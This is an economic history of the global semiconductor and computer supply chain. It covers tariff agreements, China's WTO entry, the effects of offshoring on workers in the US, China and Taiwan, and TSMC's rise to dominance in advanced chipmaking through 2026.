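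By then American trade policy was no longer helping. Micron filed a dumping case against the Korean companies in 1992. The Commerce Department first calculated a margin of 87.4% for Samsung, then cut it to 0.74% after seeing the company's actual costs.

The agreement probably made Korea's rise faster and less risky, but it did not cause it. The size of its contribution remains uncertain because nobody can know what would have happened without it. The United States had set out to weaken Japan's position in memory, and Korea took over much of that position. Hyundai and LG (formerly Goldstar) merged their chip businesses in 1999 into the company that is now SK hynix, Samsung's Korean rival in high-bandwidth memory.

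### Why small tariffs matter when production is divided

Tariffs on chips had been high in many places. In the early 1980s the European Community charged 17% and South Korea 30%. Even a much lower rate can be expensive when a product crosses several borders before reaching its final buyer.

Suppose a part worth $100 passes through three countries that each charge a 5% tariff on its full value, including the duty already paid. The part costs $105 after the first border, $110.25 after the second and $115.76 after the third, an increase of 15.8% even though nobody has done any work on it. With five borders, the increase would be 27.6%.

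The duty is even larger relative to the work done at each stop. If a plant adds $10 of assembly to a $100 part, a 5% duty on the finished product comes to $5.50, more than half of what the plant charged. A company would send the work there only if that saved more than $5.50. If the tariff applied only to the work done abroad, as under the American tariff item 807.00, the duty would be 50 cents.

Few companies paid the full amount in the example. Free ports charged no duty, and many governments exempted imported parts that a factory would process and export. To use these exemptions, a factory might have to be in a special zone, keep separate records of its imports or pay the duty if it sold to local customers. Removing the tariff made these conditions unnecessary.

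### The Information Technology Agreement

In December 1996, at a WTO conference in Singapore, 29 governments signed the Information Technology Agreement (ITA), a declaration that they would remove their tariffs on information technology products. They included the United States, Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. The ITA would take effect only if its participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in these products. The first signatories had about 83%, but others, including Malaysia, Thailand and India, joined in time. The cuts began on 1 July 1997, and most of the tariffs reached zero by 2000. *Factors Affecting U.S. Trade and Shipments of Information Technology Products* (Canavan, Carr and Johnson, 2002) counts 37 original participants. By February 2001 there were 56.

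The 90% threshold was needed because countries could benefit from the ITA without joining it. Participants wrote the zero rates into their WTO schedules, the binding lists of their maximum tariffs. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a member that offers a tariff rate to one member must generally offer it to all. Mexico, for example, stayed out of the ITA and kept its own tariffs but could still export computers duty-free to the countries that had joined. If many large traders had done the same, the participants would have opened their markets and got little in return.

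The agreement covered computers and their parts, semiconductors, the machines that make them, telecommunications equipment, software on disks and some scientific instruments. It left out most consumer electronics, such as televisions. This distinction became hard to apply as products began to combine functions. A flat-panel display with a digital connector could be classified as a duty-free computer monitor or as a video screen subject to duty.

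The European Union charged duties on some of these displays, as well as on set-top boxes that could connect to the internet and record, and on machines that combined printing, scanning, copying and faxing. In 2008 Japan, the United States and Taiwan challenged the duties at the WTO (Japan's case is DS376). In August 2010 a WTO panel found that the European Union had broken its tariff commitments by putting some products of all three kinds in categories subject to duty. The European Union said in July 2011 that it had made the necessary changes, but Japan still had concerns.

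The ruling settled how existing commitments applied to a few products, but the participants had to negotiate again to add products to the 1996 list. In December 2015, at a WTO conference in Nairobi, more than 50 members agreed to remove duties on 201 more products, which accounted for about $1.3 trillion in annual trade. The new list included newer kinds of chips, more chipmaking equipment, lenses, satellite navigation devices and medical scanners. China took part in the expansion, although it had been outside the WTO when the first agreement began.

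### China's WTO entry and the move to the mainland

In the 1990s, American computer companies were already changing where they got their hardware. The table shows where the United States imported computer equipment from, including parts and peripherals such as printers. The shares come from trade figures that Canavan and colleagues compiled.

| Source | Share of US computer imports, 1991 | Share, 2000 |
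|---|---|---|
| Japan | 36% | 16% |
| Singapore | 17% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 14% | 12% |
| Canada | 8% | 4% |
| South Korea | 5% | 9% |
| Mexico | 2% | 10% |
| Malaysia | 2% | 9% |
| China | 1% | 12% |

Imports from China grew about 55-fold, from $194 million to $10.6 billion, before China joined the WTO in December 2001. Joining did not lower the American tariff on Chinese computers, because the United States already applied its normal rates to China. But Congress could have withdrawn those rates in any year, which would have been a serious risk for a company planning to build a factory in China for American customers. The United States made the rates permanent from the start of 2002.

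China's own rules changed more. It cut its tariffs, joined the ITA and agreed to stop requiring foreign investors to buy local parts or export a set share of their output. Other WTO members could now bring complaints against it. In 2004 the United States brought the first such case, over tax refunds that favoured chips made in China. China agreed to end the refunds in 2005.

At the same time, many computer brands were giving up their factories. IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard increasingly paid contract manufacturers to build complete machines. Canavan and colleagues explain that a contract manufacturer could buy parts for several brands at once, get new models to market faster and save its customers the cost of equipment. This was especially useful for computers, which went out of date quickly. Some of the largest contractors, such as Solectron and Celestica, were North American. Taiwanese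 contract manufacturers often helped design the computers as well, particularly laptops.

Foxconn was one of the first large Taiwanese electronics companies in mainland China. It opened a factory in Shenzhen, near Hong Kong, in 1988 and expanded from connectors and cases into assembling whole computers. Laptop assembly moved later, because Taiwan's government did not allow its companies to assemble laptops on the mainland until November 2001. Quanta, Compal and other producers then built large plants around Shanghai and nearby Suzhou, and many of their parts suppliers followed. By about 2006, Taiwanese companies built most of the world's laptops and assembled nearly all of theirs on the mainland.

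Taiwan lifted its ban in the same months that China joined the WTO, so their effects are hard to separate. The ban more directly explains when laptop production moved to China, since companies could not have moved earlier whatever China's tariffs were. Lower wages and existing suppliers there gave them strong reasons to move as soon as they could.

Taiwan was more cautious about chips and limited its semiconductor companies' investment in mainland China, partly for national security and partly to protect an industry it had supported for decades. Its most advanced fabs therefore stayed on the island while computer assembly left.

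These moves turned China into the main destination for the world's chips. Bown reports that China became the largest consumer of semiconductors by 2005 and was buying more than half of them by 2012. Its share of world semiconductor imports rose from 1% in 1995 to 23% in 2019, while the American share fell from 27% to 5%. Americans still used chips, but more of them arrived inside finished devices. Factories in China depended on imported advanced chips for phones and computers, while chips made in China were at least a generation or two behind. China's large share of assembly therefore gave it little control over the most valuable parts.

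### How much did the agreements matter?

Canavan and colleagues of the US International Trade Commission concluded that trade agreements affected American trade in the 1990s less than growing demand and the spread of production abroad did. Growth rates support their conclusion, since American imports of computer equipment rose by 19% a year from 1991 to 1996, before the ITA, but by 8% a year from 1996 to 1998 and 12% a year from 1998 to 2000.

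American computer imports from Mexico doubled between 1994 and 1996, probably more because of a weaker peso than because of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The agreement took effect in January 1994, but duties on computers within North America were already negligible. The peso collapsed at the end of that year, which made Mexican labour much cheaper in dollars. Exchange rates also help explain Japan's decline in the table, because a strong yen made Japanese exports expensive and encouraged Japanese companies to move production to China and Malaysia.

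This evidence ends in 2000, too early to measure the full effect of the ITA or anything that followed China's WTO entry. It also relies on American imports, which are poorly suited to measuring the effect of tariff cuts because American tariffs were already low. The larger cuts were in other countries, including some that parts passed through before they ended up in American computers.

High tariffs clearly affected where companies manufactured. Yoffie found that American companies built fabs in Europe in the late 1960s and early 1970s largely because of Europe's 17% duty, along with pressure from governments and their preference for local suppliers. By 1974 American companies had 24 fabs there. He argues that they would have preferred to export if there had been no barriers, because transferring designs and getting another fab working properly was costly. Removing such tariffs would make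 it easier for a company to supply the world from a few large fabs, so the agreements may have spread assembly across borders while helping to concentrate fabrication.

Falling transport costs can explain very little of the trade in chips. By 1992, shipping an ordinary chip in a plastic package cost only two or three cents, and distribution and transport together made up 1–2% of costs. A 17% duty on a $2 chip would have been 34 cents, more than ten times the freight. Cheaper freight probably mattered more for desktop computers and monitors, which are much heavier for their price.

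Company strategy is harder to measure, but it helps explain why production stayed in place after costs changed. By 1992, the direct labour in a chip cost between 10 and 20 cents in Southeast Asia and between 12 and 50 cents in the United States. For simple chips, lower inventory costs could cancel that difference, but companies still expanded many of their Asian assembly plants. Texas Instruments had built factories in Japan when import restrictions made it hard to sell there from abroad. After Japan relaxed those restrictions in the mid-1970s, the company did not move the work back to the United States, and by the 1980s it was exporting chips from Japan.

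## What offshoring did to electronics workers, 1980s to 2025

By 2014, American multinationals in the semiconductor industry employed 218,300 people at home and 386,700 abroad, three-quarters of them in Asia, according to Barbe and colleagues. Brown and Linden concluded that early fears of losing American chip jobs had proved unfounded, because companies used offshoring to become more competitive. Research on imports from China found heavy job losses across American manufacturing, from which many workers did not recover. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an industry's success doesn't necessarily help the workers who have lost their jobs in it.

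### American chip and computer workers

Brown and Linden argued that sending assembly to Asia cut costs, which helped American chipmakers survive against foreign competitors, and that Asian foundries later allowed new American firms to specialise in design. They had little useful data on jobs, so they relied on dozens of interviews with engineers and managers. Engineers and managers know a great deal about company strategy, but probably less about what happened to assemblers after a layoff.

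Brown and Linden were less sure about chip design, which companies had also begun moving to cheaper countries. They found that some American design engineers faced at least short-term displacement. In *Semiconductor Engineers in a Global Economy*, they examined government job figures for 2000 to 2005. The number of electrical, electronics and computer hardware engineers in the American chip industry rose from about 30,000 to 41,000, and their pay rose faster than inflation. But employment in the wider engineering group, which includes technicians and drafters, fell from 132,150 to 95,520. This implies that jobs in the rest of the group fell by almost half, although the comparison is inexact because the government changed how it classified industries. Prospects had also worsened for older workers and for those in the lowest jobs.

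That paper left out assembly because engineers made up only 6% of the staff at a typical assembly plant, and assembly's move abroad had mostly affected other workers.

Production workers again lost the most jobs between 2006 and 2016. The table adds up Barbe and colleagues' figures for 2006–11 and 2011–16 and gives pay in 2016 dollars.

| Occupation in the US chip industry | Change in jobs, 2006–16 | Average pay, 2006 | Change in average pay, 2006–16 |
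|---|---|---|---|
| Management | −6,270 | $144,406 | +$18,307 |
| Computing | −4,170 | $98,227 | +$9,397 |
| Engineering | −1,850 | $85,466 | +$6,952 |
| Office support | −10,870 | $43,128 | +$775 |
| Production | −50,760 | $35,488 | +$373 |

More than a quarter of the production jobs disappeared, and pay for those that remained rose by about 1% over ten years. Engineers lost jobs in the first five years but regained most of them in the next five.

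Average pay across the industry rose by $7,706, but that figure is a poor guide to how workers fared, because an average also rises when low-paid people leave. Between 2006 and 2011, average pay rose by $2,519, but Barbe and colleagues calculated that it would have risen by only $762 if the mix of occupations had stayed the same. Workers did better in the second period, when pay rose in almost every occupation.

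The figures do not separate jobs that moved abroad from those lost to automation and mergers. They include makers of circuit boards and connectors but leave out fabless firms such as Nvidia, so they miss much of the growth in design that made Brown and Linden optimistic.

Office staff in the computer industry lost jobs too. Dedrick and Kraemer (2009), in *Offshoring and Outsourcing in the PC Industry*, report that the United States lost over 125,000 computer hardware jobs between 1985 and 2005, while world production more than tripled. From 1998 to 2003 alone, it lost about 40,000 production jobs and nearly 60,000 others. They could not separate the effect of offshoring from that of automation.

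Job-loss figures don't count work that never started in the United States. Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, moved production to Singapore a year after its founding. As laptop sales grew, the new engineering jobs went mostly to Taiwan.

Cheap hardware probably created jobs too. American employment in software and computer services grew from about 600,000 in 1985 to 1.9 million in 2000, as more people and businesses could afford computers that needed software and support. Dedrick and Kraemer add that the biggest job losses came at computer companies that went out of business, which supports Brown and Linden's view that keeping all the work at home might have eliminated even more jobs. But the new programming jobs were little help to assemblers who could not do them.

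### Imports from China

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people tend to live and work. It measured how much each zone's industries competed with growing Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007.

If computer imports from China rise by $10 billion and a zone has 2% of the country's computer-making jobs, the economists assign the zone 2% of the increase, or $200 million. If 200,000 people work there, its exposure is $1,000 per worker. They did this calculation for 397 manufacturing industries and added up the results.

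Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories too. To isolate the part of the rise that came from China's growing strength as an exporter, the economists used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict U.S. imports from China.

"The China Syndrome," a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. On that basis, Chinese competition eliminated about 1.53 million US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly a fifth of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. This counts only the 48% of import growth that the paper attributed to Chinese supply. Counting all of it would raise the share of the fall explained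 by Chinese imports to 44%. Because the method compares commuting zones with one another, the national total would be too high if less exposed zones gained jobs as a result of the same trade.

The 1.53 million figure covers all manufacturing, and the study gives no separate figure for computers. Electronics areas did face a lot of import competition, and San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was one of the two most exposed large zones, along with Providence, Rhode Island. But when the economists left out computers, the estimated effect grew from 0.60 to 0.68 points. The overall result does not depend on computers, and a dollar of computer imports seems to have displaced fewer American jobs than an average dollar of other imports. The economists suggest that demand for electronics was growing in all rich countries and that China was partly replacing suppliers such as Japan.

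The study also does not separate offshoring from foreign competition. A laptop that an American brand ordered from a factory near Shanghai counts the same as one from a Chinese rival.

Autor and colleagues found little sign that zones exposed to Chinese imports were losing manufacturing jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, before most of the growth in those imports. Their main estimates also adjust for each zone's manufacturing share at the start of the period. *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026) points out that this kind of adjustment can hide an earlier decline, because a zone's manufacturing share in 1990 partly reflects the jobs it lost in the 1980s. Some of the job losses attributed to China may therefore have had older causes.

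*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that traced individual workers from 2000 to 2019, helps explain how a place can recover when its workers do not. It found that after 2010 the exposed zones more than made up for their lost jobs. The new jobs were mostly in services such as shops, hospitality, health care and schools, and many went to people starting their first job. Workers who had been in manufacturing were more likely than similar people elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, and less likely to move to another area for work. The worst-affected workers tended to have low pay and no college degree to begin with.

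The follow-up covers all manufacturing, so it does not prove that chip assemblers had the same experience. But it weakens any argument that they must have done fine because their industry did.

### Assembly workers in China

Offshoring brought many jobs to Asia. China's share of world computer hardware production rose from 7% in 2000 to 32% in 2005. Foxconn had more than 200,000 employees by the mid-2000s and over 800,000 by 2010. Pay rose as factories competed for workers. Shenzhen, where Foxconn had its biggest plant, increased its monthly minimum wage from 1,100 yuan in 2010 to 2,030 yuan in 2015, well ahead of inflation.

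In 2010 at least 14 workers at Foxconn's plants in mainland China died by suicide. Most were young migrants from the countryside, and many lived in company dormitories. Foxconn hired counsellors, put up safety nets and raised basic pay from 900 to 1,200 yuan a month. The deaths also led Apple and other customers to look more closely at conditions in the plants. Some commentators argued that Foxconn's suicide rate was below the national rate, but the comparison was weak because the national figure included elderly people and people too ill to work, while Foxconn's employees were mostly young and healthy. Suicide rates also can't be used to determine why each person died.

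In 2012 the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group that Apple had recently joined, inspected three Foxconn plants and surveyed about 35,000 workers. Chinese law allowed 36 hours of overtime a month on top of a 40-hour week, but during busy periods people worked more than 60 hours a week. About 43% of those surveyed had experienced or witnessed an accident. Some 64% said their pay did not cover basic needs, and about a third wanted longer hours to earn more. The association also found managers on the plants' union committees.

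Foxconn's main promise was to bring working hours within the law by July 2013. By the end of that year, the association found that Foxconn had met a 60-hour weekly limit, but that many employees were still working more overtime than the law allowed. The audits therefore brought some improvement in hours, but not full compliance.

Overuse of agency workers also continued after the audits. The campaign group China Labor Watch reported that they made up about half the staff at Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou in August 2019. Chinese law set a limit of 10%, and Apple and Foxconn acknowledged that the plant had too many.

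### Illness in chip plants

Chip workers face different risks from computer assemblers because chipmaking uses solvents and other hazardous chemicals. Hwang Yu-mi started work at a Samsung chip plant south of Seoul in 2003 and died of leukaemia in 2007, aged 22. Her father and other campaigners founded SHARPS, a group that collected similar cases from Samsung's chip and display factories.

To get compensation from South Korea's state insurance, the families had to show that the work had caused the illness. But they had little information about the chemicals in the plants, some of which Samsung treated as trade secrets. A court accepted in 2011 that Hwang's death was work-related, and an appeal court agreed in 2014. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled, in a display worker's case, that courts could count a company's refusal to provide information in the worker's favour.

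Samsung and the campaign group SHARPS reached a settlement in November 2018. Samsung apologised for not managing health risks properly and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (about $133,000) per person for listed illnesses, including cases dating back to 1984. It did not admit that its factories had caused them. The settlement meant that many workers did not have to prove what had caused their illness, but it left open the scientific question of whether factory work was the cause. In 2019, South Korea's occupational safety agency published a ten-year study of about 200,000 chip workers. It found that women in the industry had died of leukaemia at 2.3 times the rate of women in the workforce as a whole. This supports the campaigners' suspicions, but the study cannot identify which chemical was responsible or which cases were caused by the work.

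In an earlier case in Taiwan, work at the plants of the American electronics company RCA poisoned women on the production lines, according to Chiu's *Human Circuits in Cold War Taiwan*. RCA also helped start Taiwan's chip industry by training 19 Taiwanese engineers in the United States, who went home to build the island's first demonstration factory for integrated circuits. Chiu criticises historians for treating the poisonings and the training as separate stories.

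### Migrant workers in Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwanese chip companies now hire many workers from Southeast Asia because they cannot find enough locally. On some production lines, almost all the workers are Filipino, according to reporting by the news outlet Rest of World, summarised in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taiwan* (2025).

For the second part of that investigation, *Workers describe abusive treatment in Taiwan's semiconductor factories*, Liu and Beltran (2025) spoke to more than ten recent arrivals, who described night shifts of up to 16 hours, verbal abuse and threats of deportation. One woman said she worked 12-hour night shifts processing components for chips used by Apple, Nvidia and others, and that managers forced her to resign after she complained of bullying. A man who tested servers for Elon Musk's xAI said he was paid less than he had expected and lost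 bonuses over minor productivity problems.

The packaging company ASE told the reporters that it investigates complaints of bullying, and it states in its published reports that foreign and local employees get the same benefits. The server maker Super Micro said it follows local and international labour law. Apple, Nvidia, Tesla and xAI did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre invited them to comment.

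About a dozen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and the reporters spoke mainly to people with complaints. Electronics Watch's *Seeds of change for migrant workers in Taiwan’s semiconductor plants* (2026) has stronger evidence, though from a single unnamed factory. A Taiwanese group that runs shelters for migrants tried to investigate four plants without success before it gained access to workers at a fifth. It interviewed nine Filipinos individually, held group discussions, visited dormitories and checked contracts against payslips.

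The contracts promised free accommodation, but the payslips showed that the company deducted dormitory fees from the pay of everyone interviewed, even those who lived elsewhere, leaving them with less than the legal minimum wage. Migrants also received only a quarter of their Taiwanese colleagues' night-shift supplement. The factory broadly accepted the findings and began planning changes. A labour ministry official quoted in *Taiwan Offers Economic Haven for Filipino Migrants* said that Taiwanese law ensures equal treatment, but the payslips suggest that migrants at this plant did not receive it.

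Many migrants also start work in debt. JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026) explains that recruitment agencies compete for employers' contracts by charging the workers instead. Taiwan limits these fees, but its rules do not cover agencies based abroad. Workers often borrow to pay the fees and can take more than a year to repay the loans.

The World's *Silicon sweatshops* (2017) describes one migrant worker at Wintek, a Taiwanese electronics company, who earned the minimum wage of about $550 a month but took home $300 during the first year. The rest went on tax, dormitory and broker fees, and "forced savings" that the broker held until the contract ended. The broker also held the worker's passport.

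### Why workers had little bargaining power

The threat of relocation was probably one reason wages stayed low. Companies moved computer assembly from the United States to places such as Singapore, Malaysia, Ireland and Mexico, and Dedrick and Kraemer found that these places then lost work to China, so workers could see that a plant might close. There is much less evidence on whether managers used this threat in pay talks or how far it held wages down. The rapid rise in Chinese wages suggests that a shortage of workers could matter more. Chip fabs are also much harder to move than assembly lines, which gave memory workers a stronger position when they later fought over bonuses.

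Thin profit margins probably made contract manufacturers resist pay rises. Dedrick and Kraemer's interviews with laptop manufacturers and their suppliers found that computer brands expected them to cut costs by 5–7% every quarter, or roughly 19–25% over a year. Cheaper parts could provide some of that saving, but the manufacturers made a profit of only about 1–2%. If a manufacturer charged $500 for a laptop, spent $10 of that on wages and earned $10 in profit, doubling wages would wipe out its profit unless the brand paid more. Covering the increase would raise the laptop's price by only 2%. The interviews document the pressure on suppliers, but it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that suppliers passed it on to workers.

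Workers also had no direct way to bargain with the brands that put this pressure on their employers. Apple could demand an audit of Foxconn and threaten to take its orders elsewhere, but it did not employ Foxconn's workers and had no duty to negotiate with them. Agencies and brokers further separated workers from the brands. At the factory that Electronics Watch investigated, the complaints went through the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body, before the company agreed to act. This helped the workers, but it depended on outsiders taking up their case.

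Chinese workers could not legally form unions outside the official federation, a further disadvantage that had little to do with supply chains. They would have found it hard to bargain collectively even with a generous employer who had no plans to move.

Taiwan's legal restrictions on changing employers left migrant workers few ways to escape abuse and still stay in the country, according to Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains. In 2023 Taiwan's main government oversight body recommended easing the restrictions gradually. Transparentem had interviewed over 90 migrants at 13 factories outside the chip industry, some of whom had paid recruitment fees of up to $6,000. Debt also made it harder to leave, because a worker who went home early lost the wages needed to repay the loan. Electronics Watch found that chip workers also feared being sent home. There is therefore more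 direct evidence that visa rules weakened workers' bargaining power than that relocation or thin margins did.

Some migrants have organised anyway. Filipinos at Taidoc, a Taiwanese maker of medical devices, formed a union in 2025 and complained about recruitment fees, dormitory rules and the dismissal of pregnant workers, according to GoodElectronics' *Filipino migrants at Taidoc resist union busting practices*. The company denied wrongdoing, and the dispute was still escalating in February 2026.

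That month, Taiwan signed a trade agreement with the United States that capped American tariffs on its goods at 15%. In return for this and other concessions, Taiwan promised to ban recruitment fees for migrant manufacturing workers within three years and to stop employers and brokers from keeping these workers' identity documents, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade pact includes forced labor import ban* (2026). In April the government proposed a law on identity documents that did not cover the fees. In July the labour ministry rejected a petition to drop the fee ban, saying that the trade agreement required it, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOL stands by ban on migrant-paid recruitment fees despite petition* (2026).

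A ban would help only if it also stopped agencies abroad from collecting the money, and it would not by itself let migrants change jobs freely. Taiwan has separately promised to make it easier to form a union, but it has five years to do so.

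## How advanced chipmaking came to depend on a few firms, 1987 to 2026

Computer brands could move laptop assembly to another country or supplier, but buyers of the most advanced chips gradually lost that choice. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC opened in 1987 with outdated technology and few obvious customers. State money got it started, and after that the cost of fabs and the value of experience favoured whichever company produced the most. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

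### A foundry with state backing

Taiwan had been trying to build a chip industry since the 1970s. According to a history from National Taiwan University, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) opened in 1973, RCA then transferred technology to Taiwan, and a science park opened at Hsinchu in 1980. ITRI also spun off a chipmaker, UMC, the same year.

Taiwan still trailed the leading companies. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, recalled in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang* that RCA's technology was probably a generation old when Taiwan licensed it in 1975. By 1987 ITRI had fallen another generation and a half behind, because a laboratory without large-scale commercial production could not keep up with Intel or Texas Instruments.

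Chang had run the chip business at Texas Instruments before moving to Taiwan in 1985 to lead ITRI. A few weeks after he arrived, K.T. Li, a government minister, asked him to plan a new chip company in about four days. Chang thought Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property, but might become good at manufacturing. He therefore proposed a company that would make only chips designed by other companies, a plan he later called "the least evil choice".

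Chipmakers had sold spare fab capacity before TSMC, but customers distrusted them. Hutcheson (2017), in *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980's*, explains that when demand recovered, the fab owners dropped outside customers to make their own, more profitable chips, and that some copied the customers' designs. TSMC promised never to compete with its customers and had no chips of its own to favour.

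Philips, the Dutch electronics group, was the only large private company willing to invest in TSMC. The analysis firm TechInsights puts the initial funding at $48 million, with 48.3% from a state development fund and 27.5% from Philips. The government pressed Taiwanese companies to provide the rest. A leading-edge fab already cost about $100 million, so TSMC started in a fab it leased from ITRI.

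TSMC would probably not have opened without the state, but state support does not explain why it grew so much larger than its competitors. UMC came out of the same government programme seven years earlier, but it had 3.9% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

### Designers without fabs

Few companies in 1987 designed chips without also making them. Chang had met many designers who wanted to start their own businesses but could not raise the money for a fab, and he hoped a foundry would let them leave their employers. Better design software also meant that designers no longer had to be so close to the factory. Hutcheson describes how they once cut mask patterns by hand while keeping the chip's logic in their heads, before software did this work.

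At first TSMC mostly did work that large chipmakers had no capacity for or no longer wanted, and it lost money in 1987 and 1990. The few fabless firms then in business preferred Japanese manufacturers, which had better technology and which they already trusted. From about 1991 the number of fabless firms grew quickly, and so did TSMC. Nvidia, founded in 1993, became a customer later in the decade.

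Fabless firms' share of world chip revenue rose from just under 4% in 1994 to more than 15% in 2004, according to Macher, Mowery and Di Minin's *Semiconductors*. Of 640 fabless firms in a 2002 count, 475 were in the United States, and American firms placed over 60% of orders by value at the four largest foundries from 2000 to 2004. The foundries thus helped the United States keep its lead in design while more manufacturing moved to Asia.

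Macher and colleagues also explain why sharing a fab made sense. Products were going out of date faster, so a company that built a fab for one chip could not be sure of keeping it full for long. A foundry could replace one customer's falling orders with another's rising ones. Sharing suited the most advanced DRAM less well, because its designers and manufacturers gained more from working inside the same company.

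### Why the largest producer keeps its lead

A fab cost less than $10 million in the 1970s, according to Hutcheson, and a leading-edge one now costs tens of billions. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, so they hardly fall when orders drop.

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and its owner spreads the cost over five years, or $4 billion a year. If the fab processes 400,000 wafers a year, the building and machines cost $10,000 per wafer. If it processes only 200,000, they cost $20,000 per wafer. If each wafer sells for $15,000, the busy fab covers this cost and the half-empty one loses money on every wafer. A company with fewer orders could build a smaller fab, but it would still have to pay its engineers to develop the manufacturing process, which costs about the same however many wafers it makes.

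Experience also matters, largely because it raises the yield, the share of chips that work. When Chang joined Texas Instruments in 1958, the yield on his transistor line was practically zero. After three months of adjusting temperatures, pressures and materials, he raised it to between 25% and 30%. On a modern wafer that costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips, raising the yield from 25% to 80% would cut the cost of each working chip from $400 to $125.

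In the late 1960s Chang and the Boston Consulting Group based a pricing policy on the "learning curve", the idea that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time a company doubles its total output to date. If costs fall by 20% per doubling, after *n* doublings they are 0.8ⁿ times what they were. A company that has made eight times as many chips as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit costs are 0.8³, or about 51%, of the rival's. Texas Instruments cut its prices every quarter, even when the market did not demand it, expecting that higher sales would bring more experience and lower costs, and its market share kept growing.

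The 20% is only an illustration, and real leads are less secure than it suggests. Engineers change jobs, equipment makers pass on know-how, and every new process requires some relearning. TSMC started far behind and caught up, as Korean companies did in memory. Macher and colleagues report that established chipmakers supplied process technology to foundries in Taiwan and Singapore, often in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips. But TSMC caught up when a fab cost about $100 million. A newcomer today would need hundreds of times as much, and its best potential customers already have a supplier.

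About two dozen companies made leading-edge logic chips in the early 2000s. Many of them later kept their older production lines but stopped paying for new generations. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as a separate foundry, GlobalFoundries. IBM then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometre process (such names now label a generation of technology, not a physical dimension of the chip). Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing at the leading edge. The economics had been discouraging for years. In 2007 Chang cited an analyst's calculation that TSMC had earned 110% of all the profit that specialist foundries had ever made, so the others had lost money overall.

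Samsung and Intel still compete with TSMC in advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Making these chips in large numbers and at good yields is harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, no other foundry has competitive volume at TSMC's most advanced processes. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that by the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 3-nanometre chips 33%.

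The gap in spending is very large. TSMC (2026) reported $15.7 billion of capital spending in the second quarter alone, more than the $12.63 billion that Samsung's foundry business took in sales in all of 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its spending plan for the year to $60–64 billion, partly to speed up investment in 2-nanometre production and packaging.

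### How much leading-edge production does TSMC have?

Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92%, but that number comes from a 2021 report and is too old to describe the market in 2026. Recent revenue figures provide a rough minimum for TSMC's share.

TSMC had revenue of almost $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's foundry business $3.26 billion and the Chinese foundry SMIC just over $3 billion, according to TrendForce data in 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue in late 2025 and 79% by the third quarter of 2026. At the lower percentage, TSMC earned nearly $30 billion from advanced chips in the second quarter. Even if all of Samsung's and SMIC's foundry revenue also came from advanced chips, which greatly overstates their position, TSMC would have about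 80% of the three firms' combined revenue from those chips.

The true share is probably well above that. The estimate leaves out the processors Intel makes for itself, and it describes a company rather than the island of Taiwan. That company now also makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

### The only maker of EUV machines

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV lithography machines from ASML. In these machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into plasma that gives off light. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines keep it in a vacuum and steer it with extremely smooth mirrors.

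ASML spent about two decades developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and other companies and governments helped pay for the work. In the late 1990s it joined research that Intel and American national laboratories had begun. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy stakes in ASML and contribute €1.38 billion to its research. The following year ASML bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source. Chipmakers began using ASML's EUV machines in volume production around 2019. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals in older lithography, never sold a commercial EUV machine.

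The chipmakers therefore helped create the monopoly they now depend on. They had good reason, because without EUV they would have had to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slow and lowers the yield. Funding two competing suppliers would have cost far more. ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and a second company would have to spend billions before it knew whether it could win any of those sales.

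### Packaging ties the processor to its memory

TSMC's lead in making processors also helped it in advanced packaging. A lithography machine can print only a limited area of silicon in one exposure, so designers make larger accelerators by joining several chips and placing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around them. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company was mass-producing packages with five times the area of a single exposure and that he knew of no one else who could. TSMC was also developing packages with nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

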